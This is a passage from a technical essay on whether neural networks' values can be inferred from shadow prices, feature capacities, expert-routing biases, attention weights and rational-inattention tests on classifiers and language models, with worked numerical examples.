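Setting the Lagrangian's derivatives with respect to the multipliers to zero gives the layer equations, which are the network's forward calculation. Setting its derivatives with respect to the activations to zero gives B_N = ∂C/∂x_N for the last layer. For every earlier layer, B_k equals B_{k+1} multiplied by the slopes of layer k+1. This is the backpropagation rule, so each multiplier B_k is the gradient of C with respect to x_k.

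A multiplier gives the change in the loss per unit added to an activation, with all later layers recalculated. Flux balance analysis defines a metabolite's shadow price in the same way, and in both cases the sign depends on convention. Writing the constraint as x_k − F_k(W_k x_{k−1}) reverses the sign of every multiplier. Because a lower loss is better, an activation's shadow price is minus its gradient.

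Le Cun borrowed the method from optimal control, where the steps are moments in time and the multipliers measure how much a system's states are worth, much as state values do for an agent.

The toy cell's constraints allow many allocations, and the objective picks one. A network has nothing to allocate, because the input and the weights determine every activation. Optimality requires that the derivatives with respect to the weights are also zero, but the prices exist whether or not they are. Even an untrained network with random weights has a full set of prices, so their existence is no evidence that the network optimises anything.

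### A two-layer example

Consider a network with inputs x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, two hidden activations and one output:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) = 4
- h2 = max(0, x1 − 2x2) = 1
- y = 2h1 − 3h2 = 5

If the objective is the output, the price of h1 is 2 and the price of h2 is −3. One more unit of x2 raises h1 by 1 and lowers h2 by 2, so the price of x2 is 2 × 1 + (−3) × (−2) = 8. The price of x1 is 2 − 3 = −1. At these prices, the inputs are worth −3 + 8 = 5 in total and the hidden activations are worth 8 − 3 = 5. Each layer breaks even, like the running reactions in the toy cell, because the layers have no constant terms.

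These prices, like the toy cell's, hold only over a limited range. Once x2 passes 1.5, h2 stays at zero, so the price of x2 falls from 8 to 2 and the price of x1 rises from −1 to 2. Increasing x2 from 1 to 2 therefore raises the output by 5, rather than the 8 implied by the original price.

Now suppose that the objective is to minimise the squared error, (y − target)². The table gives the shadow prices for three possible targets.

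| | Output itself | Target 7 | Target 5 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of x1 | −1 | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| Price of x2 | 8 | 32 | 0 | −16 |
| Price of h1 | 2 | 8 | 0 | −4 |
| Price of h2 | −3 | −12 | 0 | 6 |

The weights, the inputs and the output are the same in every column. With a target of 5 the network is exactly right, so every price is zero, even though the output still depends on every activation. With a target of 4 every price has the opposite sign from the one it has with a target of 7. These prices measure importance to whichever output or loss the analyst chose. The analyst can't use them to discover an objective, because calculating them requires choosing one first.

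Training uses these prices to calculate the derivative for each weight, which is the price of the activation the weight feeds multiplied by the activation it comes from. With a target of 7, the derivative for the weight from x1 to h1 is 8 × 3 = 24, so training increases that weight. By the end of successful training, each weight's products add up to zero across the training examples, but the prices on a single example usually aren't zero. The software normally calculates no gradients when the finished network is in use.

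In a market, by contrast, prices help determine the allocation. Wentworth's *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* describes three hypothetical companies that turn natural gas into ethylene, ethylene into polyethylene, and polyethylene into tupperware. The first makes a = √x units of ethylene from x units of gas, the second makes b = 1 − 1/(a + 1) units of polyethylene, and the third makes ln(b) units of tupperware. Each company takes prices as given and maximises its profit, so it buys its input until another unit costs as much as the extra output is worth.

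With 9 units of gas and the price of tupperware set to 1, polyethylene costs 1/0.75 = 1.33. Ethylene costs 1/16 of that, or 0.083, and gas costs 1/6 of the price of ethylene, or 0.014. Backpropagation through the same three formulas gives the same numbers. (The made-up formulas also give a negative amount of tupperware, which doesn't affect the slopes.)

Wentworth limits the claim to markets at equilibrium and compares markets out of equilibrium to an unusual variant of gradient descent. The companies can buy more or less at the going price, a choice that layers lack. A network has a similar choice only where training or routing divides something up.

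### Features that share dimensions

Training has to divide the dimensions of a layer among features, which are properties of the input such as "is written in French". Networks represent features as directions in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with D dimensions has room for only D directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than D features, some directions overlap, and reading one feature picks up interference from others. Researchers call this superposition.

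Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure the share of a dimension that each feature gets. If w_i is the direction of feature i, its capacity is

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)².

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two equally strong features that point in opposite directions have 1/2 each, and three spread evenly in a plane have 2/3 each. The capacities can't add up to more than D.

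Scherlis and colleagues then look for the capacities that minimise the loss. The Lagrange multiplier on total capacity, λ, is the price of a dimension. At the optimum, a little more capacity would reduce the loss at the same rate, λ, for every partly represented feature. The rate may be higher for features that already have a whole dimension to themselves, and lower for features that the network ignores. λ therefore acts as a cut-off, like the one in Robert's hospital budget.

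For example, suppose two features share one dimension and the loss is 4(1 − C1)² + (1 − C2)², so the first feature is four times as important. The marginal values are equal when 8(1 − C1) = 2(1 − C2). Since C1 + C2 = 1, the optimal capacities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the price of a dimension is the shared marginal value, 1.6.

An analyst who sees capacities of 0.8 and 0.2 and knows that the loss is quadratic can recover the ratio of 4 to 1. But the same capacities are optimal for other losses with other ratios.

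| Loss from a feature with importance a | Importance ratio implied by capacities of 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|
| a(1 − C) | 1 to 1 |
| a(1 − √C) | 2 to 1 |
| a(1 − C)² | 4 to 1 |
| a(1 − C)³ | 16 to 1 |

We can infer from the capacities which feature has the higher marginal value at a given capacity only if we specify how quickly returns diminish. In the first row, returns don't diminish at all, so any split of the dimension is optimal if the features are equally important, and we can infer nothing from the split beyond their equal importance.

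The model that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly has a similar problem. Its task is to calculate a weighted sum of squared features, Σ v_i x_i², with too few dimensions, and the weight v_i is the importance of feature i. The features are independent and have the same distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best allocation depends on their kurtosis k, the average of x_i⁴, which rises as features become rarer. For a partly represented feature,

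v_i/λ = C_i (k − 3)/(k − 1) + 2/(k − 1).

Suppose again that the capacities are 0.8 and 0.2. If each feature is present 36% of the time and uniformly distributed when present, k is 5 and the first feature is 1.5 times as important as the second. If the features are present only 1.8% of the time, k is 100 and the first is 3.7 times as important. So the analyst needs to know how common the features are as well as the form of the loss.

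When k is below 3, the D most important features get one dimension each and the rest get none, so the allocation reveals only which features are in the top D. Even when k is higher, a capacity of 1 shows only that v_i is at least λ, and a capacity of 0 shows only that it is at most 2λ/(k − 1).

Scherlis and colleagues trained small networks and found that the capacities roughly matched their formulas. They also studied a toy model from Anthropic that reconstructs its inputs. Over a wide range of importance, a feature's capacity in that model stayed close to 1/2, presumably because pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could keep sharing a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. An analyst could then infer very little about a feature's importance from a capacity of 1/2.

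### Capacity in trained networks

Capacity has a positive price only if it is scarce. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that trained toy models operate close to the limit on total capacity, so an allocation problem is a reasonable description of them, though it need not describe every network. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review evidence that a single neuron can respond to several features even when there is room to separate them all. Random starting weights can put several features on the same neuron, and some forms of training leave them there. The allocation then reflects the network's history, and an analyst who assumed scarcity would wrongly infer the features' importance from it.

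Sharing a dimension can also be useful when features tend to occur together, because each then helps to reconstruct the other. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examines a model that compresses words into 800 dimensions. A linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well despite their overlap, while the other 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. As the model got wider, the directions for the months became orthogonal, while those for Roman numerals still overlapped in an orderly pattern. The overlaps depend on how often words occur and which words accompany them, so a word with low capacity doesn't necessarily matter less to the loss.

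Experimenters define the features in a toy model, but in a language model they have to find them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a long list of directions and approximates each set of activations using a few of them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses these autoencoders to estimate how many features a network effectively represents. However, as Shi and colleagues point out, an autoencoder can split one feature into several, which would divide that feature's capacity among them and make each look less important. They also cite work in which autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several tests. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the capacities belong to real features.

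Shi and colleagues stress that capacity describes only the geometry of the directions. A feature can take up a whole dimension even if later layers don't use it. To find out whether later layers use a feature, researchers have to change it and measure the effect on the output.

### Prices on experts

Some networks contain prices that an analyst does not have to infer. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many parallel subnetworks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token (a word or part of a word) and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Without correction, routers tend to overload some experts and leave the hardware for the others idle. The underused experts also learn less because they see fewer tokens, so the router sends them even fewer later.

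DeepSeek balances the load across its experts by adding a bias to each expert's score. After every batch of training data, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by a small fixed step, such as 0.001, and raises the bias of each underused one. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2026) shows that this procedure approximately solves a linear program that assigns tokens to experts to maximise the total score, subject to a fixed number of experts per token and an equal number of tokens per expert. The biases are dual variables for the limits on the experts. Since the software adds the bias to the score, an expert's price is minus its bias.

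*Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Sun, 2025) starts from nearly the same program but subtracts the dual variable from the score, so that variable is already a price. Sun's algorithm recalculates the prices within each batch. In a model with 16 experts, the busiest expert received on average 6% more tokens than an equal share, compared with 13% for DeepSeek's method and 39% for a training-loss penalty on imbalance. Changing the prices sends tokens to different experts.

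For example, suppose a router assigns four tokens to two experts, A and B, which have two slots each. Its scores for A exceed its scores for B by 3, 2, 1 and −1, so without a price, A would receive three tokens. If a price between 1 and 2 is subtracted from A's scores, only the tokens with margins of 3 and 2 go to A, and the other two fill B.

The ends of this range are the amounts by which the total score changes when one slot moves in each direction. Moving a slot from B to A would raise the total by 1, because the third token could then go to A. Moving a slot from A to B would lower it by 2. The toy cell had a similar range of prices at its kink.

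*Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result. Apart from exact ties in the total score, only one balanced assignment is best, but a range of biases can support it. For any two experts, the scores of the tokens assigned to them limit the difference between their biases. In the example, the tokens at A keep the price from exceeding 2, and the tokens at B keep it from falling below 1.

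The algorithm determines which price in the range appears. If DeepSeek's rule were applied repeatedly to the same four tokens, the price of A would rise by 0.002 each time, because A's bias falls while B's rises, until it stopped just above 1. Sun's rule would set the price at exactly 1, provided the scores are high enough that its floor of zero doesn't interfere. Neitemeier and colleagues calculate biases from quantiles of the score margins. Starting from zero, one round of their rule sets the price at 2, and a second round on the same tokens sets it at 1. They note that a single update doesn't generally solve the whole dual problem.

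The range should be much narrower in practice, because a batch can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, many with margins close to the cut-off. The bias would still measure congestion under the designers' quota, as the price of oxygen in the toy cell measured a shortage. The price of A is positive because more tokens score highest there than A has slots for. If the designers gave A three slots and B one, a price of zero would be enough, even with the same experts and router scores.

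The program maximises the router's scores, which are only a rough guide to how useful an expert will be for a token, rather than minimising the network's training loss. In longer training runs by Neitemeier and colleagues, the model with the highest average accuracy, 50.5%, had the worst balance over whole batches, while the model with the best balance scored 48.3%. They ran each setting only once, so chance may explain the difference, but the result gives no reason to think that better balance lowers the loss.

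In *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) make the designers' role more explicit. They interpret the dual variable as an expert's accumulated congestion cost and use it in a penalty added to the training loss. A function φ, which the designers choose, converts each expert's average routing probability into its price. Suppose expert A's average is 0.75 and expert B's is 0.25. If φ is half the sum of squares, the prices equal these averages and differ by 0.5. If φ is negative entropy, which Chen and colleagues recommend, each price is the logarithm of the average plus 1, and the prices differ by about 1.1. Usage is the same in both cases, so the extra difference comes from the choice of φ.

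### Attention as a fixed budget

A language model uses attention to combine information from different tokens. For each token it processes, an attention head gives every available position a score s_i and a weight a_i. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is Σ a_i v_i, where v_i is the information at position i, called its value vector.

The usual formula for the weights, softmax, solves an allocation problem. Suppose the head has one unit of attention to divide, and the objective is the weighted sum of the scores plus a bonus for spreading attention out:

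maximise Σ a_i s_i − τ Σ a_i log a_i, subject to Σ a_i = 1.

The second term is τ times the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are all equal. With a multiplier μ on the budget, the condition for an optimum is

s_i − τ(log a_i + 1) − μ = 0.

Solving for a_i and choosing μ so that the weights add up to 1 gives

a_i = exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ).

Softmax attention weights maximize the weighted sum of the scores s_j plus τ times the entropy of the weights, subject to a budget that requires the weights to sum to one. The price of this budget is μ = τ log Σ_j exp(s_j/τ) − τ. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a small increase in the budget would raise the objective by 1.41 per unit. With τ = 2, the weights are more even, at 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As τ approaches zero, the problem becomes a linear program and all the attention goes to the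 highest score.

The entropy term makes the inverse problem easier than it is for a linear program, where many objectives can have the same corner as their optimum. Here the weights determine every difference between scores, since s_i − s_j = τ log(a_i/a_j). Only a constant added to all the scores remains unknown.

We learn little about values from this, though. Any set of positive weights is optimal for some set of scores, so the fit is always perfect. The analyst also has to know τ to recover the scores, which anyone with access to the network can read directly. The allocation problem describes the softmax formula, which the designers chose, and the scores are only an intermediate step towards the network's output.

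### Whether attention weights explain outputs

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights in text classifiers and question-answering models often correlated poorly with gradient-based measures of importance. They could also find very different weights that left a model's prediction almost unchanged. These results challenge the common practice of using attention weights to explain a network's outputs, which many researchers adopted because the weights look like a record of what the network used.

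Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that whether attention weights explain a model's predictions depends on what counts as an explanation. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for one prediction at a time while leaving the rest of the model alone, which doesn't produce a working alternative model. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to use different attention weights, the models sometimes matched the original predictions. But the new weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler model, so the original weights had captured something about the task, even if other weights could produce the same predictions.

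A small calculation shows why both sides have reasonable arguments. Suppose an attention head gives three positions weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their values are the single numbers 2, 0 and 6. The output is 1.4 + 0 + 0.6 = 2.

| Position | Attention weight | Change in output per unit of value | Change in output per unit of score | Output without the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 2 |
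| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.56 |

Changing the value at a position changes the output by the attention weight per unit, so the weight is exactly the price of that value when the objective is the head's output. Changing the score instead changes the output by a_i(v_i − 2) per unit, because more attention to one position means less to the others. Position 1 has 70% of the attention, but its score has a price of zero because its value equals the attention-weighted average of 2. Removing the position and sharing out its attention among the others in proportion to their weights leaves the output at 2.

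So the weights measure the effect of changing values on the head's output, but they can be misleading about the effect of changing attention or removing a token. They also leave out how later layers in a full network transform that output.

The fixed attention budget in large language models creates a further difficulty. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), Xiao and colleagues found that many heads assign a large share of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. The pattern persisted when they replaced the tokens with line breaks. They attributed it to the requirement that attention weights add up to 1, which means a head must assign weight somewhere even when no token is useful.

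In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights don't have to add up to a fixed total, and the sinks did not appear. The original models had put weight on the start of every text because the designers' fixed budget made them assign more attention than they needed. An analyst who inferred priorities from those weights would have wrongly concluded that the models valued the start of the text.

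## Inferring values from what image classifiers learn to distinguish

Attention weights are a poor guide to priorities partly because designers fix both the total amount of attention and the formula for dividing it. Economists have a way to infer priorities from a record of mistakes, without measuring anything internal. For example, a radiologist who almost never misses a tumour but often mistakes old scars for new ones has probably put more effort into detecting tumours, where the stakes are higher. An image classifier, a network that gives each picture a label, also makes some mistakes more often than others, and a few researchers have tried to infer what it values from these differences.

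The method comes from rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims pioneered. A rationally inattentive decision-maker first chooses how closely to look, weighing the benefit of better information against its cost, and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Some mistakes therefore result from a reasonable decision not to look harder. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) shows which patterns of mistakes fit this theory and how much they reveal about the cost of information.

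### Two tests on two small networks

The data are the chances of each answer given the truth. Imagine two networks that sort the same 100 photographs, 50 of cats and 50 of dogs:

| | Cats labelled "cat" | Cats labelled "dog" | Dogs labelled "cat" | Dogs labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 45 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Network 2 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 45 |

Both networks label 75 photographs correctly, but network 1 is better with cats and network 2 with dogs.

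Write P_k(x, a) for the number of photographs of type x to which network k gives label a, and u_k(x, a) for the utility of doing so. The first test is called "no improving action switches". For every network and every pair of labels a and b, it requires

Σ_x P_k(x, a) u_k(x, a) ≥ Σ_x P_k(x, a) u_k(x, b).

Replacing one label with another throughout must not raise utility. Suppose labeling a cat correctly is worth 1 and a mistake is worth 0. Network 1 labels 45 cats and 20 dogs "cat". If labeling a dog correctly were worth more than 2.25, changing all of those labels to "dog" would raise utility. The network also labels 30 dogs and 5 cats "dog", so labeling a dog correctly must be worth at least 1/6. The same reasoning for network 2 puts the value between 4/9 and 6.

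The second test, "no improving attention cycles", compares the networks with each other. Let V(k, j) be the utility that network k would get from network j's information:

V(k, j) = Σ_a max_b Σ_x P_j(x, a) u_k(x, b).

The maximum lets network k relabel each of network j's piles to suit its own utility. For any cycle of networks, the test requires

V(1,1) + V(2,2) + … + V(n,n) ≥ V(1,2) + V(2,3) + … + V(n,1),

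so passing the information around the cycle must not raise the total. The table applies this to three candidate pairs of utilities, all of which pass the first test.

| Utility of a correct cat and a correct dog | Total with own information | Total after swapping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1: 2 and 1. Network 2: 1 and 2 | 240 | 210 | Passes |
| Both networks: 1 and 1 | 150 | 150 | Just passes |
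| Network 1: 1 and 2. Network 2: 2 and 1 | 210 | 240 | Fails |

In the last row, each network would do better with the other's information, which no cost of information can explain. If C_k is the cost of network k's information, then network k's choice is optimal when V(k,k) − C_k is at least V(k,j) − C_j for every other network j. Adding these inequalities around a cycle cancels the costs and leaves the second test. Conversely, if no cycle improves the total, some set of costs makes every choice optimal. The two tests therefore hold exactly when some utility and some cost of information explain the data. This assumes that a given piece of information costs the same whichever network uses it.

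The example also shows why it helps to know either the utilities or the costs. With the utilities in the first row, network 1's own information is worth 120 to it and network 2's is worth 105, so network 1's information can cost at most 15 more than network 2's. The same comparison for network 2 shows that network 1's information can cost at most 15 less. If the analyst knew instead that the costs were equal, they could infer that network 1 values a correct cat at least as much as a correct dog, and that network 2 has the opposite preference. If they knew neither, the data would be consistent with the networks having different preferences or no preference at all. When every network has the same utility, swapping information between them can't change the total, so differences in cost can account for all the differences in what they learned.

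*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents the inequalities as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The method requires at least two environments with different rewards and returns a set of possible utilities and costs instead of a single estimate.

### 200 image classifiers

Hoiles and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Estimating Rationally Inattentive Utility Functions with Deep Clustering for Framing*, used this kind of test on people who comment on YouTube videos. They concluded that the commenters were rationally inattentive and preferred videos that seemed popular. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, then applied the two tests to 200 neural networks.

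The networks had five well-known architectures: LeNet, AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-50 and Network-in-Network. They learned to classify the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures split evenly into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy used three learning-rate schedules, which halved the size of the training steps every 20, 30 or 40 passes through the data. For each architecture and schedule, they compared 20 networks that differed only in how long they had trained, from 10 passes to 200, and treated them as 20 decision-makers with the same cost of information.

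Every group passed both tests. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also measured the margin, which is the slack in the inequalities after adjusting for the size of the utilities. Uniform guessing has a margin of zero. When each network could have its own utility function, the margin averaged 0.0035 for LeNet and AlexNet and 0.0122 for the other three architectures. When all 20 networks in a group had to share one utility function, the average fell to about 0.0004.

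The larger margins come from a very flexible model, which can have more adjustable numbers than the data it explains. A utility function for ten classes and ten labels has 100 entries, so 20 utility functions and 20 costs make 2,020 adjustable numbers. The behaviour of the 20 networks consists of only 1,800 independent probabilities, 90 for each network.

The networks were also almost certain to pass. Suppose every network gets a utility of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a mistake. The first test then requires only that trucks be the most common pictures among those labelled "truck", and likewise for the other labels, which is true of any reasonably accurate classifier. The second test holds with equality because all the networks have the same utilities. Slightly raising each network's utility for the answers it gives more often than the others do can turn that equality into a positive margin,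 as in the first row of the cat and dog table. The result therefore shows that the networks are fairly accurate and differ from one another, but it is little evidence that they weigh anything against a cost.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy acknowledge some of these limits. They point out that a single network always passes the test, which they compare to fitting a line through one point. They also note that a utility of zero for every outcome, with zero information cost, fits any data. Inverse flux balance analysis has the same problem if all the weights can be zero.

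### Trucks, ships and learning rates

Because many utility functions fit, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy selected a "sparsest" shared one for each group of networks. These functions assign utility only to correct labels, so each class has a single utility value. For VGG16 on the first schedule, trucks had the highest utility, 170.69, and ships the lowest, 1.43. They concluded that VGG16 prioritises classifying trucks correctly about 100 times more than ships.

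The other two schedules give a different picture:

| Passes before each halving of the step size | Trucks | Ships | Cats | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 170.69 | 1.43 | 33.67 | 154.77 |
| 30 | 11.90 | 145.99 | 297.61 | 154.10 |
| 40 | 17.09 | 20.28 | 11.11 | 10.78 |

On the second schedule, ships have about 12 times the utility of trucks. The architecture and the pictures are the same, and the dataset contains as many ships as trucks, so nothing in the task explains the reversal. The rest of the ranking is also unstable, with Spearman correlations of −0.28, −0.47 and −0.22 between the three VGG16 rankings of all ten classes. If the utilities measured a real priority of the architecture, these correlations should be strongly positive.

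AlexNet shows the same instability. Its utility for ships was 60 on the first schedule, 534 on the second and 8 on the third.

The rule for choosing among solutions probably contributes to this. The sparsest solution minimises the sum of the utilities while keeping the sum of their squares fixed, which favours unequal utilities. For example, utilities of 0.6 and 0.8 sum to 1.4, while utilities of 0 and 1 sum to only 1, although the squares sum to 1 in both cases. The method therefore favours the most unequal utilities that the data allow, and a small change in the data can change which class has the highest utility.

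The data are consistent with a wide range of utilities because accurate networks make few mistakes. With utilities of 170.69 and 1.43, the first test requires the pictures labelled "ship" to include at most one truck for every 119 ships. A network that rarely confuses the two can meet this requirement whichever label has the higher utility, but one that often confuses them cannot. A perfect classifier would pass the first test with any positive utilities for correct labels. So as networks improve, it becomes harder to infer from their mistakes which mistakes would matter most.

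Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also used the model to make predictions, which is a better test than checking its fit. They trained networks on pictures with 11 levels of added noise and found a utility function for each level. To predict accuracy at a level halfway between two of these, they interpolated between the two utility functions and solved the forward problem. The average error for each architecture was roughly 3 to 4 percentage points, and the largest error for any class was 5.9 points.

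This is useful for avoiding training more networks, but it adds little support for the utilities. Accuracy usually changes gradually with noise, so averaging the accuracies at the two neighbouring noise levels might predict just as well. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy do not report that comparison, and instead discuss interpolating between the networks' weights, which they consider intractable.

### A fixed capacity or a cost of learning

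An analyst who trains a network already knows one objective, because the training loss is written in the code. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) criticise the earlier approach for treating the utility as unknown. They take the loss as given, vary it, and infer only the cost of learning. The decision-maker in their model is the training procedure, which in effect chooses the finished network.

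They compare two theories. In the first, the training procedure has a fixed set of things it could learn, called its capacity, and picks whichever gives the lowest loss. This is how training is usually understood. In the second, some ways of learning also take more resources than others, and the procedure trades off those resources against the loss.

Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* how to tell fixed-capacity learning from costly learning. If capacity is fixed, whatever someone learned in one situation was also available in the others, so no single swap of information between situations can improve the result. If learning is costly, a single swap may look better as long as no complete cycle of swaps does.

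They illustrate this with an experiment in which people judged whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls on a screen were red. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 percentage points of probability of winning a cash prize. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 67% to 71%, 72% and 75%, so people evidently tried harder when more was at stake. At the lowest reward, they would have earned about 0.2 points more with the accuracy they achieved at the 40-point reward, which contradicts a fixed capacity. But at the 40-point reward, they would have earned 1.6 points less with the lower accuracy. Swapping the two accuracies would therefore have reduced their total earnings, which is still consistent with costly learning. In another experiment, where people judged angles, the data gave no strong evidence against a fixed capacity.

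### Chest X-rays with a known loss

Caplin and colleagues trained CheXNeXt, a neural network that detects diseases in chest X-rays, to detect only pneumonia. They used 112,120 X-rays, of which about 1.3% were labeled as pneumonia. The network gives each X-ray a score, a, between 0 and 1. The loss is −β log(a) if the patient has pneumonia and −(1 − β) log(1 − a) otherwise, so a higher β increases the penalty for missing pneumonia. The researchers set β to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, trained the network at least 400 times with each value, and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of chance.

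The first test asks whether the scores suit the loss. If the true chance of pneumonia is γ, the score that minimises the expected loss is

a = βγ / (βγ + (1 − β)(1 − γ)).

With β = 0.99, an X-ray with the average 1.27% chance of pneumonia should get a score of 56%. The scores closely followed this formula at all three weights. A doctor who read them as probabilities would be badly misled, but anyone who knows β can reverse the formula to recover the probabilities.

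Caplin and colleagues did this, then calculated how well the information from each network would perform under each loss. The table gives the average losses multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

| Loss used to judge the network | Trained with 0.7 | Trained with 0.9 | Trained with 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| Weight 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| Weight 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

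The network trained with a weight of 0.7 has the lowest loss in every row. If training found the best network within a fixed capacity, the lowest loss in each row would belong to the network trained on that row's loss, so Caplin and colleagues could reject a fixed capacity (p = 0.001). The differences are small, since training with 0.99 instead of 0.7 raises the loss in the last row by less than 0.4%, but they show that training on a goal does not always produce the network that serves it best. A hospital that considers a missed case 99 times worse than a false alarm might do better to train with a more even weight and adjust the scores afterwards.

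The results pass the test for costly learning. If the networks trained with 0.7 and 0.99 swapped information, the loss in the last row would fall by 0.005, but the loss in the first row would rise by 0.012, so total loss would rise. The comparison between 0.7 and 0.9 is much closer. To five decimal places, that swap would lower one loss by 0.00253 and raise the other by 0.00255.

That margin is so thin that passing the test means little. When Caplin and colleagues resampled the data, costly learning fitted exactly in only 53% of the samples. They argue that the test was still powerful, because any other assignment of the three networks' information to the three losses would have violated the condition. This is some evidence that what the network learns responds to the loss in an orderly way, but it is better described as a failure to reject costly learning than as a confirmation.

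### What the pseudo-cost measures

Because the losses are known, the working-paper version, *Modeling Machine Learning* (2022), uses the same inequalities to calculate limits on the costs. In the units of the table, the information from training with a weight of 0.7 must cost between 0.00253 and 0.00255 more than the information from training with 0.9, and between 0.0070 and 0.0125 more than the information from training with 0.99. The most useful information therefore has the highest cost, which the theory requires to explain why training with the other weights did not find that information.

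The first of these estimates looks precise only because the margin is narrow. The difference in cost must lie between the amount by which the swap lowers one loss and the amount by which it raises the other. When these amounts are almost equal, the difference in cost can barely vary, and a slightly different sample would leave no cost that fits.

The result is whatever penalty would make the outcome of training look like an optimal choice. Caplin and colleagues call it a "pseudo-cost" because it need not correspond to time, energy or money. They mention ways the loss could affect how much a network learns. For example, their training code reduced the step size when progress stalled and stopped early based on the loss on a separate set of images. Such rules could end training sooner with one weight than with another, though nobody designed them to economise on information.

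The rarity of pneumonia suggests another possible explanation. At a weight of 0.99, the roughly 1,400 X-rays with pneumonia carry more than half of the total weight in the loss, compared with about 3% at a weight of 0.7. Training that depends so heavily on a few images may be noisier and produce a worse network. The analysis would treat this, like any other effect the loss leaves out, as a sign that the information was too hard to learn, even if both kinds of training used the same amount of computing. A similar error occurred with the toy cell, where leaving the protein limit out of the model made the limit's effect look like a preference for fermentation.

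Researchers could test whether a pseudo-cost reflects a real computational cost by comparing it with measurable quantities, such as the running time, energy use and number of passes through the data that Caplin and colleagues suggest. A strong correlation would support that interpretation, while no correlation would suggest that the pseudo-cost summarises quirks of the training procedure.

Caplin and colleagues also connect the pseudo-cost to implicit regularisation, the idea that training favours simpler networks even when the loss does not reward simplicity. If that idea is right, a pseudo-cost could reveal a preference that the programmers never wrote down. It would be the training procedure's preference for a certain kind of network, and would not show what the finished network values.

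### Tests on language models

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, extended the two tests to agents built on LLaMA, Mistral and ChatGPT, with tasks such as detecting hate speech and judging product quality. They report that the agents behave like rationally inattentive utility maximisers. In one design, the language model only answers set questions about a text. A separate program then updates the probabilities and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent maximises a utility because its designers programmed it to, so the test is more informative for a language model used on its own.

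For those models, Jain and Krishnamurthy estimate the utility as in the work on image classifiers, either by finding the largest margin or by choosing the sparsest solution. The same cautions apply, since a model that usually gives the right answer will pass the test easily, and many utilities besides the sparsest may fit.

They justify the approach partly by comparing rational inattention to the attention layers in a language model, and call self-attention a special type of rational inattention. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) develops a mathematical connection between the two. The resemblance is real, but the two inequality tests use only the classifier's answers and the true labels, so a pass would mean the same for a network with no attention layers.

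Other researchers have tested whether language models' choices are consistent in the classical economic sense. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that models can look rational in some narrow areas and fragile in others, and that the results depend on the prompt and model version. It also questions how well the theory applies to language models, since the theory assumes a single agent choosing within explicit budgets, while the tests treat the prompt as a budget and the generated text as the chosen goods.

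*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives an example of this fragility. Its models made coherent trade-offs between risk and return and rarely contradicted themselves across separate menus of investments, yet they often divided their money differently between identical portfolios when the labels or positions changed. Unlike an image classifier, a language model often reads its options from a list, so an analyst applying the two inequality tests to one should shuffle the order of the answers before measuring how often the model chooses each. Otherwise a habit of picking the first option could look like a high utility for whatever was listed there.

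## Inferring values from how an agent spends compute

An image classifier does the same number of calculations for every picture, so its priorities can show only in its mistakes. A reasoning model, a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can also vary how much it computes, perhaps using a hundred tokens on one question and ten thousand on another. If it allocates tokens well, the allocation depends partly on how much it values each answer, so an analyst could try to infer its values from its token use.

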